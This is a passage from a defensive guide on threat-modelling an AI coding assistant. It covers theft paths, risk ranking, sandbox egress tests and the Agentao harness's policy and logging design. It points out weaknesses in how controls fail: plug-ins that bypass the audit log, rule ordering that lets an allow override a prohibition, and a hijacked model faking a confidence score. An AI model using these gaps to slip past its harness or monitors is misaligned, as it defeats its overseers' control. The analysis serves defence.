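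Twelve is the safer count because documentation sites often include comments and examples from users. If strangers couldn't write anything on the permitted sites, web pages would no longer be an untrusted source, and the three other pairs that start from them would close too, leaving nine open.

One control therefore cuts 67% of the theft paths and closes 25% of the pairs, so anyone who reports such a percentage should also say what was counted.

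### Deciding what to fix first

Teams usually rank risks by scoring the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. This is quick and makes people state their assumptions, but the multiplication is hard to defend because the ranking can change with the numbers chosen for the impact levels, even if the risks stay the same. Suppose a team gives a false note in memory a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 2, and gives the destruction of customer data a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5. The note ranks first, by 8 to 5. If the five impact levels were 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 instead, which may be closer to how losses grow, the destruction of the data would rank first, by 100 to 12.

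Likelihood is also unreliable when attackers choose where to attack. Once the team closes the easiest path, attackers are more likely to try the next one, so the old scores no longer apply. Scores can also be inconsistent, as in OpenClaw's matrix, where threats with identical ratings have different risk levels.

Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, describe ranking fixes by how many threats each one addresses. Their scanning tool, TITO, produced 204 recommendations for one agent, and encryption and secrets management addressed nearly half of the threats. Counting threats helps find choke points, but the counts depend on how finely the tool divides threats. Encryption also does little against a hijacked agent that has permission to read the data.

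For a map this small, the team could skip the arithmetic and start with gaps where an attack could do something irreversible and no tested control guards against it, which puts the plug-ins first. The team could then take the steps that affect the most paths, starting with the four untested outbound routes. Turning the automatic pause back on takes a minute, so Ben should do it immediately, wherever it ranks.

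### Testing a cell and naming an owner

Before a test, the team should write down what result would count as a failure. For the outbound limits, Ben's six routes could be a web request, a DNS lookup, a connection to a numeric address, a remote login, an upload to the package mirror, and a connection from a program the tests start in the background. Each attempt sends only a harmless marker to a server the team owns, and any marker that arrives counts as a failure. Ben has tried two routes, so the entry is 2/6 until he tries the rest, and someone may later think of a seventh.

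Ben should also run each attempt outside the sandbox, where it should succeed. Otherwise the test could appear to pass because the server was down or the script had a typo. He should check that the assistant can still download a package, since people tend to switch off a control that breaks ordinary work. He should also look for the blocked attempts in the log, which tests the observability row too.

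Every gap needs one named owner who has the authority and access to change the control. If an entry names "the team", usually nobody does the work. Where possible, a developer who didn't build the control should run the test, because the one who built it is likely to test the cases they had in mind at the time. If the team decides to accept a gap, the owner should record it as an accepted residual risk, with the reason and a review date.

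### Redrawing the map

Leath and Huang call the gradual mismatch between a system and its threat model "threat model drift", and consider it the main problem. They built a tool, TITO, to run whenever a developer proposes a code change. It compares the threats before and after the change and shows the developer only the new or altered ones, which avoids repeating the same warnings every day. It can also block the change if a threat is serious enough. Leath and Huang report that TITO changed developers' behaviour, but they give no measurements of that effect.

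For the example team, three kinds of change matter most:

- *A new tool* can add a source, a sink or both. A tool for posting to the team's chat would add a sink and therefore four pairs, or more if the assistant also read the replies.
- *A new model* returns every control that the model enforces to "untested", even if its published scores are better. The operating-system controls keep their evidence as long as their settings haven't changed.
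- *A new permission* can turn a minor path into a serious one without adding a row. If someone lets the repository token write to a public project, private code has a way out again.

A scan of the project's code would miss some of these changes. A developer can widen a token's permissions on the repository host's website, the model's provider can serve a different model under the same name, and a plug-in can update itself. TITO currently works best on the model and agent code, and its developers have yet to extend it to deployment and observability. The harness could fill part of this gap by recording its tools, model version and token permissions at the start of each session and comparing them with the map. If they differed, it would pause and notify the owner.

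This check would also miss some changes, such as when a provider alters a model without changing its version number. If each piece of evidence expired after a set period, perhaps 90 days, the team would at least have to repeat the test.

### Agentao: tying policy to evidence

Agentao, the harness that Jin and colleagues built, comes fairly close to keeping two columns of the map up to date automatically. Its policy describes the control, and its log records each decision the policy makes. The paper states its minimum trace for each call as a formal rule:

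$$\forall p \in T_{\mathrm{exec}},\quad \exists\, e_d, e_s, e_t \in \tau \ \text{ such that }\ e_d \prec e_s \prec e_t$$

Here $T_{\mathrm{exec}}$ is the set of executed calls, $\tau$ is the log, and $e_d$, $e_s$ and $e_t$ are the decision, start and end of the call $p$. A short program could check this every night. A call with a start but no decision would be strong evidence that something had bypassed the policy. Calls that the policy denies also leave a record, so the team could see that a control had blocked them.

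The rule covers only the calls that Agentao handles. A plug-in that opens a file by itself leaves no start event, so the log would still pass the check. The rule also doesn't test whether a decision was right, so the log would pass even if the policy allowed everything.

The published decision procedure checks rules in a fixed order and stops at the first match. It starts with the built-in prohibitions, then checks a block on changes in read-only mode, then any restrictions for the current run. It checks the host application's rules next, followed by those of the current mode, such as a planning mode that forbids file writes. A broad "allow" among the host's rules can therefore override a prohibition in the mode's rules, so a team should examine both the order and the first-match rule before relying on the procedure.

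The other detail is that the procedure allows by default any call that matches no rule, unless the tool's own description marks it as needing confirmation. Jin and colleagues say that Agentao refuses unknown tools and fails closed when authority is unclear, but a known tool with a careless or dishonest description could still run without confirmation. The example team could add a final rule to each mode that denies any call no earlier rule matched.

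In one case study, a support agent drafts replies to customers, and the policy lets it send one automatically if the confidence value is at least 0.9. The enforcement column should say "model" for this control, even though ordinary code in the harness performs the comparison, because the model supplies the confidence value and an attacker who controls the model can get it to write 0.95. A list of approved recipients or a person's review would be safer. To fill in the column correctly for each control in the harness, the team should check where the value it tests comes from.

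The sandbox is an optional subsystem in the paper, and Agentao's package page lists a macOS tool, sandbox-exec, for it. A team that runs the harness on Linux should check whether any operating-system sandbox is active before it writes "sandbox: on".

Jin and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety and did not measure how accurately Agentao enforces its permissions, how much it slows an agent down or how many tasks the agent completes. Their three case studies illustrate the design but don't include attacks. The design is promising because it makes a team's own tests easy to record and repeat, but a team adopting Agentao would have to start with "design only" in the evidence column.
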